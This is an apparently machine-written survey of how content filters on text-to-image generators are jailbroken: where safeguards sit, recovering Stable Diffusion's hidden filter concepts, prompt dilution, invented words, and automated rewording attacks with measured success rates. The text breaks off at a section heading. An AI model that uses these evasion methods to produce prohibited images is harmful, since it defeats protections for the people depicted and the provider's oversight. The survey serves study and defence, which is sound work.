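# Jailbreaking image generators: how content filters are circumvented and how long safeguards hold

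## How an image generator works and where its safeguards sit

Jailbreaking an image generator means getting it to produce a prohibited picture despite its safeguards, the measures meant to prevent such pictures. The generator is usually a text-to-image model, a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture, and most people use one through a chatbot or a website. Companies that offer these models publish rules against sexual, violent, hateful or deceptive images, but users and researchers keep finding ways around the safeguards that back those rules. How well a safeguard holds depends a good deal on where it sits in the process from training to finished picture, because its position determines what information it can use.

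### From a sentence to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise from the spoiled picture. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, write the picture after *t* steps as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

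where x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that shrinks towards zero as the steps go on. Training reduces the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate of it. To make a new picture the program goes the other way. It starts from pure noise, subtracts part of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt normally gives a different picture each time.

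A separate network called a text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and similar meanings have similar lists. The embedding for "dog" is close to the one for "puppy" and far from the one for "invoice". Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, fed embeddings into the denoising network through a mechanism called cross-attention. At each step, every region of the unfinished picture produces a query, and every piece of the prompt supplies a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more the corresponding value contributes to that region. In "a man in a red hat", the word "red" should therefore mostly affect the region that is becoming a hat. Rombach and colleagues also moved denoising from pixels to a smaller grid of numbers. An encoder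 compresses pictures into this grid, and a decoder turns the denoised grid into an ordinary image in one pass.

An image generator is hard to police because it responds to a prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording. Two prompts with almost no words in common can have similar embeddings and produce much the same picture, even though a keyword filter blocks only one of them.

Current generators keep this design and enlarge every part of it. The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes one in its *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The encoder is a full vision-language model that accepts pictures as well as text, so the system can create a new image or edit a photograph the user supplies. Compression shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 64 numbers in each. A second language model, the "prompt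 enhancer", expands the user's short request into a detailed one before the generator receives it.

In 2025, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, took a different approach. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), GPT-4o's image generator is part of the chat model itself and is autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece conditional on the ones before. It can also edit photographs that users upload. OpenAI's developer documentation says the chat model automatically revises the user's prompt and, by default, chooses whether to draw a new image or edit one already in the conversation. A request may therefore consist of a long exchange, several uploaded pictures and a final prompt that the user did not write. A prohibited request can appear in any one of these or be spread across all three.

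### Where a safeguard can act

Developers can apply the first safeguard before the model is trained, by removing pictures from the training data. The Qwen Team did this with a filter for "not safe for work" images, which ran alongside filters for corrupt files and duplicates. OpenAI also screens its training data with safety classifiers, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026). A data filter checks pictures one at a time, before users make any requests, and it cannot stop the model from combining things that are harmless separately. A model that has learned a politician's face from news photographs and a prison uniform from film stills can put the politician in the uniform. Uploads weaken this layer further, since users can supply a face that the training data lacked. In earlier research cited by Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content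 Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, cleaning the data also had unpredictable effects on the model, including new biases.

Once the model is in service, a prompt filter checks the user's text before the system makes an image. The 2023 *DALL E 3 System Card* from OpenAI describes two kinds of filter used together: blocklists of forbidden words, which are the crudest kind, and classifiers, which are models that sort messages into permitted and prohibited. Rejecting a request at this stage saves the computing time needed to generate an image. But the filter checks only the text, so it cannot predict which picture the random noise will lead to, and an innocent sentence sometimes produces a violating image. The filter is also a different model from the text encoder, and the two can interpret the same sentence differently, so a prompt may pass the filter and still convey its prohibited meaning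 to the generator. Systems that accept photographs also need to check the upload, preferably together with the instruction, because an ordinary holiday photograph and an ordinary instruction about clothing may each pass alone but together amount to sexual abuse of the person shown.

In a chatbot, the language model that passes requests to the image generator can also refuse them. It can use the whole conversation, which helps it detect intent spread over several messages, but a false pretext built up in those messages can mislead it. It must judge the request without seeing the finished picture. Refusals can also block permitted requests. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with prompts from red-teamers, people who try to make a system fail in order to find and measure its weaknesses. With filters alone, 95.5% of the test cases ended without a violating output. Adding refusals by the chatbot raised this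 to 97.1% but lowered the share of permitted requests fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%.

Rewriting the request is a gentler option. According to Microsoft's documentation, its hosted version of DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts by default to steer them away from public figures, copyrighted characters, sexual content and violence, and the same prompt can give different results from one run to the next. Not all rewriting is for safety. The Qwen Team trained its prompt enhancer with rewards for visual consistency, aesthetic quality and some rules about the text, but none for safety. If the only prompt filter runs before the rewriter, nothing checks the text that reaches the generator.

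A developer can also change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it no longer draws a given kind of content. This is called concept erasure. It applies to every request, regardless of who is asking or why, so a model that can no longer draw nudity cannot draw it for an anatomy teacher either. Its advantage is that it remains part of the model when others download it. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them without the developer's prompt and output filters, which are separate software. The only safeguards left are the changes the developer made to the data and the weights, and a user can train those weights further.

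The output filter is a classifier that checks the finished image before the user sees it. It is the only one of these checks that examines the image itself, so clever wording in the prompt affects it only by changing the image. The filter cannot determine from the pixels whether the person depicted exists, whether she consented, or whether the flood in a convincing news photograph happened. Some developers have replaced the simple classifier with a model that reasons about the written rules, which may help with borderline cases but does not supply those missing facts.

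The last layer is the user's account, where a company can review past requests, look for patterns and suspend users. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its image models attach a stable identifier to each of their own users for "safety monitoring and abuse detection". Monitoring can detect what every other layer misses, such as a hundred near-identical requests of which ninety-nine failed. It usually comes too late to stop the image that got through, and it does not cover people who run the model at home. It also hinders research. Riccio and colleagues found the image service Midjourney especially hard to audit because repeatedly submitting prompts that its filter flagged put their access at risk.

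### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets prohibited content out of a system despite its safeguards. The term therefore doesn't cover a prompt that produces a picture the developer's rules allow, however distasteful, or a prompt given to a system with no safeguards, such as a downloaded model running without filters.

Rules differ between providers. Riccio and colleagues compared the published guidelines of five providers in mid-2024 and found that all five prohibited harassment, violence, explicit sexual content and "shocking" images. Only OpenAI and Midjourney also listed non-explicit nudity, and only OpenAI listed politics. An image could therefore break one service's rules and be allowed on another. Filters also don't match the published rules exactly. The same researchers sent 161 prompts to five models, mostly asking for realistic depictions of people on themes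 that attract social stigma. The services blocked 24.17% of the 805 attempts, including portraits of people with severe acne, which no published rule forbade. A user who rephrases that request until it works has circumvented a filter but has not jailbroken the model in the sense used here.

Tests of safeguards differ in how much access the tester has. In a black-box test, the tester can only send requests and see results, like any customer. In a white-box test, the tester has the model's internals (weights, architecture and code). Truong and colleagues add a "grey-box" case, in which the tester can extract the half-denoised images between steps but not the weights. White-box access makes it possible to calculate which change to a prompt will affect the model most, so white-box results tend to reflect a stronger attacker than the ordinary users of a commercial service. A black-box tester can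 see that something intervened but not always which layer, as when Riccio and colleagues got a black screen, or three pictures where they expected four.

A judge, either a person or a model, also has to decide whether each picture breaks the rule, and judges make mistakes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts counted as successful, so it depends on what the tester counts as an attempt and as a success. In one run reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce violations. Its judge, a model that graded each image ten times and took the consensus, found 685 violating images. The filters would have stopped all but 27 of them. The "failure rate" is 22.0% if it means the share of all images that were violating, 3.9% if it means the share of violating images that the filters missed, and 0.9% if it means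 the share of all images that were violating and would have reached the user.

### Why two filters may be little better than one

Developers rely on several layers because no single one is good enough, and the benefit depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose that a prompt filter lets through 10% of bad requests and an output filter also lets through 10%. If their errors are independent, the share that passes both is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same requests, it is 10%, and the second filter has added nothing. The general rule is

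P(both miss) = P(prompt filter misses) × P(output filter misses, given that the prompt filter missed).

The combined miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two filters' miss rates. It can also fall below 1% in this example, even to zero, if each filter catches what the other misses. Adding a mediocre filter that misses different requests may therefore help more than adding a good one that misses the same requests.

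OpenAI's counts show how often both checks fail together in a real product. Of the 685 violating images, the image check missed 87 (12.7%) and the prompt check missed 156 (22.8%). If these errors were independent, about 20 images (2.9%) would have got past both checks, but 27 (3.9%) did. The errors clustered mildly, with the prompt check missing 31% of the images that the image check missed, compared with 22.8% overall. In the product's "thinking" mode, which adds reasoning before the image appears, 12.5% got past both checks, compared with the 12.0% expected if the errors were independent.

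This is fairly good news for layering, but with a large reservation, because OpenAI designed the prompts to elicit violating pictures rather than to defeat both checks at once. An attacker can keep only the wordings that pass the prompt filter, then search among those for pictures that also pass the output filter. This search deliberately targets cases where both filters fail, so multiplying their average miss rates does not predict how often it succeeds.

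### What it means for a safeguard to last

A safeguard's durability has several parts, and it can be strong in one and weak in another. One part is resistance to new wording. A developer who learns of a successful prompt can block it within hours, but the block may not stop a paraphrase. Tests on a fixed list of prompts cannot show how well a safeguard resists new wording, a limit that OpenAI acknowledges for its own test of ChatGPT Images 2.5.

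A safeguard that blocks nearly every single attempt can still fail against repeated ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, ten attempts give 9.6% and a hundred give 63%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a prompt filter with fixed behaviour will reject the same sentence every time. But random starting noise and variable rewriting can change the outcome at later stages each time the user tries. Across a whole service, even a very low failure rate can let through many prohibited images. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports OpenAI's unaudited claim that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models. If one in a million were prohibited and got through, that would be more than 3,000 a week.

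Changes to the model can also weaken its safeguards. Further training can restore concepts that erasure removed, and a new feature such as photo editing can allow misuse that the old filters don't cover. Policies change too, which makes versions harder to compare. OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures in its DALL·E models, then with GPT-4o allowed images of adult public figures unless they opt out. A tester who counted these images as failures in both systems would mistake the policy change for a collapse of the safeguard.

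Finally, a success rate applies only to the month in which it was measured, because users share methods and attack software improves even if the developer changes nothing. Showing that a safeguard has lasted takes at least two measurements, with the same rule and the same judge, and with attackers free to use whatever they have learned in between.

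## Filters taken apart: how image classifiers decide and what they miss

Most companies run their output filters on their own servers, where outsiders can see a filter's decisions but not how it reaches them. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight text-to-image model that Stability AI released in August 2022, was an exception because the code for its output filter was public. For *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) read the code for version 1.4, worked out what the filter checked and looked for images it misjudged.

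### Seventeen hidden concepts

The filter relies on CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI. One network turns text into an embedding, the other turns an image into an embedding, and training pushes a picture and its caption towards similar embeddings. This makes it possible to compare a picture directly with a word. The filter does so by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

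When the generator finishes a picture, the filter computes the picture's embedding and compares it with the stored embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. It blacks out the picture if the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, which is between 0.18 and 0.22. (These numbers look low because CLIP rarely gives a picture and a text a score near 1, even when they match well.) If the picture comes close to any of three further "special care" embeddings, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 concepts, so it blocks more readily.

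The code contained the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary search, which attackers also use against weak passwords. They ran common English words, profanities, names of body parts and names of large Reddit forums through the same text encoder and looked for a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored embedding. For phrases of several words, they checked which single words came closest and guessed the combination. The computation took about a minute on one graphics card. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. Text is hard to calculate from its embedding, but a short English phrase on a predictable subject leaves few candidates to try.

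All 17 concepts were sexual, and the three special-care concepts all described children. The list didn't cover violence or gore, and the filter let violent pictures through when the researchers tested it. These included violent pictures of children, because the stricter thresholds applied only to sexual concepts.

### Why extra detail weakens the filter

The filter also missed sexual pictures. Rando and colleagues traced many of these misses to what they called prompt dilution, in which the picture contains a lot of detail unrelated to the explicit part. The embedding reflects the whole picture, so this detail moves it away from the forbidden concept.

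A toy calculation shows the effect. Let e be the embedding of a picture with nothing in it but the explicit subject, and let d stand for unrelated detail. Both have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. If a picture mixes one part of e with k parts of d, its embedding is e + k·d, which has length √(1 + k²). Its similarity to e is therefore

1 / √(1 + k²)

This is 1 with no added detail, 0.71 for k = 1, 0.45 for k = 2 and 0.32 for k = 3. The similarity to the filter's stored concept shrinks in the same proportion, provided the detail is also unrelated to that concept. If the bare picture scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.20, the mixed picture gets through once k exceeds about 1.1, although the explicit part is just as explicit.

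CLIP does not actually add up the parts of a picture this way, so the formula explains the direction of the effect but not its size. In the researchers' trials, one diluted description of an explicit scene evaded the filter about half the time. They tried only a few such descriptions, but writing them required no knowledge of the 17 concepts. They suggested cutting each picture into segments and checking every segment separately, which would remove the averaging but give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. Lowering the thresholds involves a similar trade-off, which developers have to weigh themselves.

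### Harmless pictures that look forbidden

False alarms were already a problem. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the filter's sexual concepts, presumably unintentionally.

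Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured false alarms on a larger scale by running the same filter, as shipped with Stable Diffusion 1.5, over some 34,000 photographs they presumed safe. ("NSFW", or "not safe for work", usually means sexual or otherwise explicit.) It flagged 4.7% of a set of people's pictures gathered from the web, 1.2% of a second set showing people, and 1.1% of photographs with no people in them. Sausages, bananas and doughnuts set it off. In the web set, it flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children under 15, compared with 4.0% for adults between 30 and 64, and 5.5% of the pictures of women, compared with 4.1% for men. The gap between women and men almost vanished in the second set. Some of the web pictures may have been suggestive, since that set had the loosest entry rules, so 4.7% could overstate the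 filter's errors. A different classifier, which also used CLIP but had a trained decision layer on top, had a much wider gap on the web set, flagging 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men.

When most pictures are harmless, even a false-positive rate of a few percent can mean that most of the pictures a filter blocks are harmless too. Suppose that 1 in 100 generated pictures is explicit, and that a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 4.7% of the others. Out of 10,000 pictures, it blocks 90 explicit ones and 465 harmless ones, so about five blocks in six are mistakes. Researchers found a similar problem in a different detector when they hand-labelled 5,000 generated images for *DiffusionDB* (2022), a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and pictures. Only 31.5% of the images the detector flagged were explicit.

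### Did secrecy help?

Rando and colleagues thought the quick recovery of the concepts illustrated an old principle of computer security, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. They argued that developers should publish what a filter checks and where it fails, so that people who build products on the model can add what is missing. They also worried that a hidden list could be used for censorship. The Stable Diffusion team and its partners acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers called this a valid point but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it.

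The researchers had the better argument about this filter. Secrecy delayed an attacker by a minute of computing, but it left an honest developer with no easy way to learn that the filter did not check for violence. The confusion lasted, as Leu and colleagues still described the filter's 17 concepts as undisclosed when they audited it almost two years later. The team's wish to spare users a list of obscenities justified hiding the words, but the team could still have told users that the filter covered only sexual content.

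The argument is weaker for a hosted service. Users of Stable Diffusion already had the embeddings and thresholds on their own computers, so documentation would have given attackers little they lacked. If a company published the weights and thresholds of a filter it runs on its own servers, attackers could look for evasions on their own computers, without sending the suspicious requests that get accounts suspended. The company could publish the filter's categories and measured miss rates with much less risk.

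### Words that no list contains

A list of forbidden words can miss gibberish as well as paraphrases. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, found that OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2 responded to apparent gibberish. When they asked for pictures containing writing, the writing was often nonsense, and they then used some of the nonsense words as prompts. One string produced birds fairly consistently, and another produced insects or other pests in about half the pictures. Strings that worked reliably were hard to find. The researchers guessed that the text encoder gave the string that produced birds an embedding close to that of "bird".

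They called this a hidden vocabulary, but in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) thought the name might mislead. Text encoders split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, and the bird string began with some of the same pieces as the Latin names of two bird families. On this explanation, the model responds to fragments of real words from its training data rather than to a secret language. Millière also showed that people can invent words that evoke a chosen subject. Some worked on both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, which has a different architecture and training data, while others produced something unrelated on DALL-E mini.

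Both papers used mostly harmless subjects such as animals, and neither measured a success rate over a large sample, so they cannot show how often a real attacker would succeed. Their results still show that a word list is inadequate on its own, because it would have to contain strings that nobody has written yet.

### Classifiers trained on photographs

Many image classifiers were trained on photographs, but an output filter has to classify generated images. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on 10,146 images, about half from the web and half from a gallery of mostly Stable Diffusion images. They scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that are flagged), where 1 is a perfect score. On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.833 for web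 images and 0.727 for generated ones.

The researchers examined the errors and found that classifiers often missed explicit content in an artistic style or in composites of several smaller pictures. They then tested this with 17 photographs that classifiers had judged correctly and 153 altered versions of them. Accuracy generally fell as the artistic style grew stronger or the grid grew finer. One classifier, however, did better on generated sexual content (0.815) than on the web images (0.692), and its developers had trained it on generated images. Such training evidently helps, but it has to be repeated as generators change. Earlier research cited by Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* found that detectors trained on pictures from older versions of Stable Diffusion did worse on pictures from newer versions until they were retrained.

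Classifier accuracy also varies widely by subject. GPT-4V, a general OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text, had the best overall score in *UnsafeBench*, 0.709, but no classifier scored above 0.533 on hateful images. GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the safe images in that category. The best specialised classifier missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Both missed the same 58 hateful images, some with neo-Nazi symbols. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open red-teaming project, similarly found that image classifiers caught 99.5% of the sexual images, 58.8% of the violent ones and 30% of the hateful ones, although the last figure rests on about a dozen images. Recognising a hateful image may require knowing the history of one small symbol, whereas nudity is usually visible without such knowledge.

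Part of the apparent error comes from the human labels. The three people who labelled *UnsafeBench* agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. In a study by Leng and colleagues, two people who labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe agreed more closely, scoring 0.786 on a similar scale. The Stable Diffusion filter matched their joint verdict on 59.0% of the images, and the best of three classifiers matched it on 89.2%. The filter's figure is low partly because the labels also covered violence, hate and politics, which are outside its scope. Researchers often use such classifiers to judge whether an attack worked. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) found widely used judges unreliable, which affects the outside tests of commercial services.

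Leng and colleagues also measured how much an output filter helped. They screened images from seven open-weight generators with an explicit-image detector and used the best classifier to grade the ones that passed. For Bagel, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, the detector cut the share of unsafe pictures on one set of provocative prompts by less than half, from 47.3% to 26.7%.

An attacker with white-box access to a filter can fool it much more reliably. Qu and colleagues altered pixels by amounts too small to notice. Random changes left nearly all of the Stable Diffusion filter's correct verdicts intact, but the strongest attack, which calculated changes from the filter's weights, reversed every one. Under the same attack, LLaVA, an open vision-language model, kept 59% of its correct verdicts on generated images. Customers of a hosted generator cannot alter a picture before the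 output filter checks it, so this weakness matters more for uploaded photographs and for platforms that scan what people post.

### The same gap in newer classifiers

General models such as GPT-4o and Google's Gemini can now serve as image classifiers, and they can interpret a scene instead of only comparing it with 17 stored concepts. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models still fail under "context shifts", in which the harmless parts of a picture change and the prohibited part stays. They generated 36,000 prohibited images in varied settings, and the classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The weakness resembles dilution but may have a different cause, since these models do not decide by a single similarity score.

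Xie and colleagues then used the missed images to train a language model that rewrites prompts. On prompts outside its training data, the rewriting made evasion up to six times as likely. It also worked on commercial systems, including the image generators DALL-E 3 and Nano Banana and the video generators Sora and Veo 3. With DALL-E 3, the chance of getting a prohibited image rose from 0 to over 50%.

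The researchers built the collection to expose failures, so the range of 4.1% to 36% does not estimate how often filters fail in ordinary use. The DALL-E 3 result is closer to real conditions, since the rewritten prompts had to get past every safeguard in the product. But it cannot show how much of the failure was due to the image classifier, because rewording a prompt can also change whether the prompt filter blocks it. A developer could probably close many of these gaps by training a classifier on the missed images. An attacker could then generate new scenes, keep the ones that the improved classifier missed, and retrain the rewriter.

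## Laboratory tests of prompt filters: automated search and paid volunteers

Xie and colleagues could not tell which of DALL-E 3's safeguards their rewritten prompts had defeated, because only OpenAI could see inside the service. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can measure a filter's effect by sending the same prompts with and without it, and they can count every request. Most of these experiments test a filter against a program that searches for wordings that get past it, and a few test a safeguard against people.

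### The search loop and its two aims

Each program takes a request that the filter blocks, rewords it and sends it to the system. If the filter blocks the new wording too, the program tries another. If a picture comes back, a judge model scores how well it shows the prohibited content, and the program uses the score to adjust its next attempt. It stops when the score passes a threshold or the attempts run out. *DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the earlier methods to this procedure. The methods differ mainly in their starting prompts, how they change the wording and which judge they use.

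*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) counts a prompt as successful only if it passes the filter and its picture still resembles what the blocked prompt asked for. The second condition is needed because a harmless prompt, such as a request for a bowl of fruit, would also pass. The paper describes all prompts with roughly the same meaning as a ball in the space of text embeddings, and the filter as a boundary that divides this space into permitted and prohibited regions. If the boundary cuts through the ball, some prompts with the prohibited meaning lie on the permitted side, and the search looks for them. A developer can move the boundary outwards to block more of these prompts, but this also blocks more harmless ones.

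The two aims pull against each other, as Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, showed with a single adjustable number. They built two random sources of prompts. One (N_t) stayed close to the prohibited request, and the other (N_c) stayed close to a version without its explicit words. They then mixed the two:

p_α = α · N_t + (1 − α) · N_c

Prompts often passed the filters more easily with α near 0, but the pictures were less explicit. With α at 1, the text filter blocked far more prompts. No fixed value was best for both passing the filters and producing explicit pictures, so the program had to learn the mixture by trial and error.

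### Altered words

Yang and colleagues describe SneakyPrompt as the first automated attack on these filters. It replaced only the sensitive words in a prompt, often with invented strings. The program learned from rewards for passing the filter and for keeping the picture close to the original request. Earlier evasion had been largely manual and less reliable. When Yang and colleagues tried the dilution method that Rando and colleagues had used on Stable Diffusion's filter, it worked 23.51% of the time.

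Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, later ran SneakyPrompt against several filters on SDXL-Turbo, a fast open-weight model from Stability AI. They used three sets of 100 prompts, most of them sexual. SneakyPrompt got every prompt past a word list, after an average of 2.1 to 5.2 requests depending on the set, although between 9% and 46% of the original prompts passed the list unaltered. It got 46% to 88% of the prompts past a text classifier, which judges the embedding of the whole prompt, with averages of 5.6 to 10.5 requests.

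These attacks used strings that are not on a filter's word list but that a text encoder still responds to, as Daras and Dimakis had found with their nonsense words. But a prompt full of odd strings no longer reads like English, and a filter can check for that. Li and colleagues tested this on MMA-Diffusion, an attack that swaps small pieces of text and usually produces gibberish. A filter that rejected prompts to which a language model assigned a low probability cut the attack's success rate to 0.0%, and one that rejected non-English words cut it to 0.1%. An ordinary text classifier may also detect the gibberish. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, at most 5% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts got past the text classifier, compared with 10% to 15% of the unaltered prompts.

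### Fluent paraphrase

Language models write readable English, so a check for gibberish does little to stop prompts they have rewritten. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) describes JailFuzzer, which uses agents built on language models to rewrite prompts. It needed an average of 4.6 requests to get past most filters. A conservative text classifier was the hardest to bypass, but JailFuzzer still succeeded more than 82.5% of the time, with an average of 12.6 requests. The classifier is vulnerable because it may detect a blunt description of prohibited content but miss a roundabout one.

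When the successful prompts from the JailFuzzer tests were sent a second time, all of them passed the text filters again, but only about half passed the filters that examine the picture. The difference arises because the random noise produces a new picture each time, while the text stays the same. A wording that has passed a fixed prompt filter once will therefore keep passing, for anyone who has a copy, until the developer changes the filter.

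Some filters, called "semantic" filters, try to judge what a prompt means instead of matching its words. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a later attack, OptJail, that passed every semantic filter in its tests more than 83% of the time. OptJail's success rate rose with the number of queries allowed, from 63% of requests with 5 queries to 78% with 10 and 99% with 50. If every query had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 63% after 5 would imply 86% after 10. The slower rise suggests that some requests were harder than others and took most of the extra queries.

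### Training once and attacking many times

The methods described so far start a new search for each prohibited request. Three newer methods focus more on improving a source of prompts, which gives the program many related wordings to draw on.

In PromptTune, a method developed by Jiang and colleagues, a language model wrote two versions of each prohibited prompt. The system tried both, and a judge based on CLIP scored how well the pictures matched the original request. The researchers then trained the language model to favor the better version over the worse one. Training raised the share of first attempts that passed the text classifier from 23–29% to 70–83%. After training, the word list blocked almost nothing.

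The researchers call the attack query-free because the trained model needs no feedback from its target. But training it took 66,000 prompts in two versions each, which comes to about 132,000 requests beforehand. A company that reviews accounts should be able to notice that many requests, unless the attacker trains the model using a copy of a similar system on their own computer.

PromptTune's bypass rate of 70% to 83% is a poor estimate of how often it produced a prohibited picture. Jiang and colleagues scored the results with MHSC, a separate classifier of unsafe images, and the scores for the trained model and the text classifier were only 0.06 to 0.10. If these are shares of all the prompts tried, as they appear to be, most of the prompts that passed led to pictures that MHSC classified as safe. The scores probably understate the success rate, because MHSC flags only clear cases and some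 of the original prompts described clothed people, but the bypass rate still overstates it.

DREAM, the method of Li and colleagues, needs no prohibited request to start from. It trains a language model to write many different prompts that all lead to a given kind of content. Training tries to minimise the average, over the prompts x that the model writes, of

E_align(x) + λ · E_div(x) + (1/β) · log p(x)

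The first term falls as the picture comes closer to a description of the prohibited content. The second rises when the prompts resemble one another, and the third penalises the model for relying on the same few choices. The constants λ and β set the balance between the terms. Some filters return only yes or no, so the researchers could not directly calculate how changing the language model would affect the outcome. Instead, they shifted the model's weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compared the results.

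Training took about 12 hours. Each of the roughly 300 steps compared at least two batches of 32 prompts, which implies at least 19,000 pictures. The trained model could write more than 1,000 effective prompts in about five minutes. Li and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if MHSC classified at least one of three pictures as unsafe. By this measure, 62.3% of DREAM's sexual prompts succeeded against a text classifier. Training used a different judge, so DREAM could not directly learn to exploit MHSC's errors. In a separate study, 30 volunteers who viewed samples of the pictures also gave DREAM the highest success rate of the methods compared.

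Zheng and colleagues designed JANUS to work without a large language model. They took 200 prompts from Civitai, a website where people share image models, and attacked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo behind a text classifier and Stable Diffusion's own image filter. A prompt succeeded if at least one of eight pictures passed the image filter and a third classifier called it explicit. JANUS had a success rate of 43.15%, compared with 25.30% for QFA, the best earlier method tested. With one picture per prompt, the rates were 12.40% and 9.85%. Each success took about 88 seconds of computing time.

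The rise from 25.30% to 43.15% may not accurately measure the improvement. The paper defines the overall success rate as the share of prompts that pass the text filter, multiplied by the share of those that succeed at the image stage. For JANUS this gives 0.9425 × 0.4665, or 44.0%, which is close to the reported figure. For QFA it gives 0.3700 × 0.2865, or 10.6%, less than half the reported 25.30%. JANUS did better by either figure, mainly because it passed the text filter far more often. On the commercial DALL-E 3, JANUS's success rate was only 3.39%.

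### Which defences stopped which attacks

These papers use different models, filters and judges, so their headline rates are not comparable. Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running ten other methods and prompt collections through the same filters on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the share of prompts that produced at least one sexual picture in three tries, according to MHSC. I2P is a collection of prompts from online forums, and Adversarial Nibbler is the open red-teaming project whose pictures were used to test image classifiers.

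| Source of prompts | No filter | Word list and gibberish check | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (written by people) | 51.5% | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| Adversarial Nibbler (written by people) | 28.3% | 4.8% | 19.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion (altered words) | 91.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| SneakyPrompt (altered words) | 61.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| JailFuzzer (paraphrase) | 72.4% | 59.1% | 42.0% |
| DREAM (trained prompt writer) | 92.2% | 67.4% | 62.3% |

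A developer who tested the word list and gibberish check only with MMA-Diffusion would have thought the filter was perfect, but it barely slowed SneakyPrompt. The text classifier stopped most SneakyPrompt attacks. Neither filter did well against JailFuzzer or DREAM. JailFuzzer's 42.0% success rate against the text classifier is about half the rate in its own paper, at least partly because a prompt in this test had to produce an unsafe picture as well as pass the filter.

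Combining filters helped, but less than their separate results would suggest. DREAM succeeded 62.3% of the time against the text classifier, 57.3% against an image classifier and 52.8% against both together. If the two filters had stopped prompts independently, DREAM would have succeeded against both about 39% of the time, but it can search for prompts that pass both. The image classifier also added little against FLIRT, an earlier attack that rewrites prompts with a language model. FLIRT succeeded 8.5% of the time against the text classifier and 7.6% against both.

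Attack studies tend to report less about the harmless requests that a filter blocks. The clearest figures from Li and colleagues are for an output filter. They used MHSC itself as the filter, and three of the researchers judged the pictures by eye. DREAM's prompts succeeded 43.3% of the time when the filter's threshold wrongly blocked 1% of harmless pictures, and 16.7% of the time when it wrongly blocked 5%. Wrongful blocks also accumulate across layers, although Li and colleagues exaggerate when they call the growth exponential. Three filters that each block 5% of harmless requests will together block 14.3% if their errors are independent, and never more than 15%.

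Fluent paraphrase defeats filters that look for suspicious wording. A language model could instead read each request and judge its intent, but OptJail's results against semantic filters suggest that this wouldn't stop every attack. It can also block legitimate requests. OpenAI found that refusals by the GPT-4o chatbot improved safety slightly but blocked many more permitted requests. That test used prompts from human red-teamers, so it doesn't show how well the chatbot would resist an optimised attack.

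### People instead of programs

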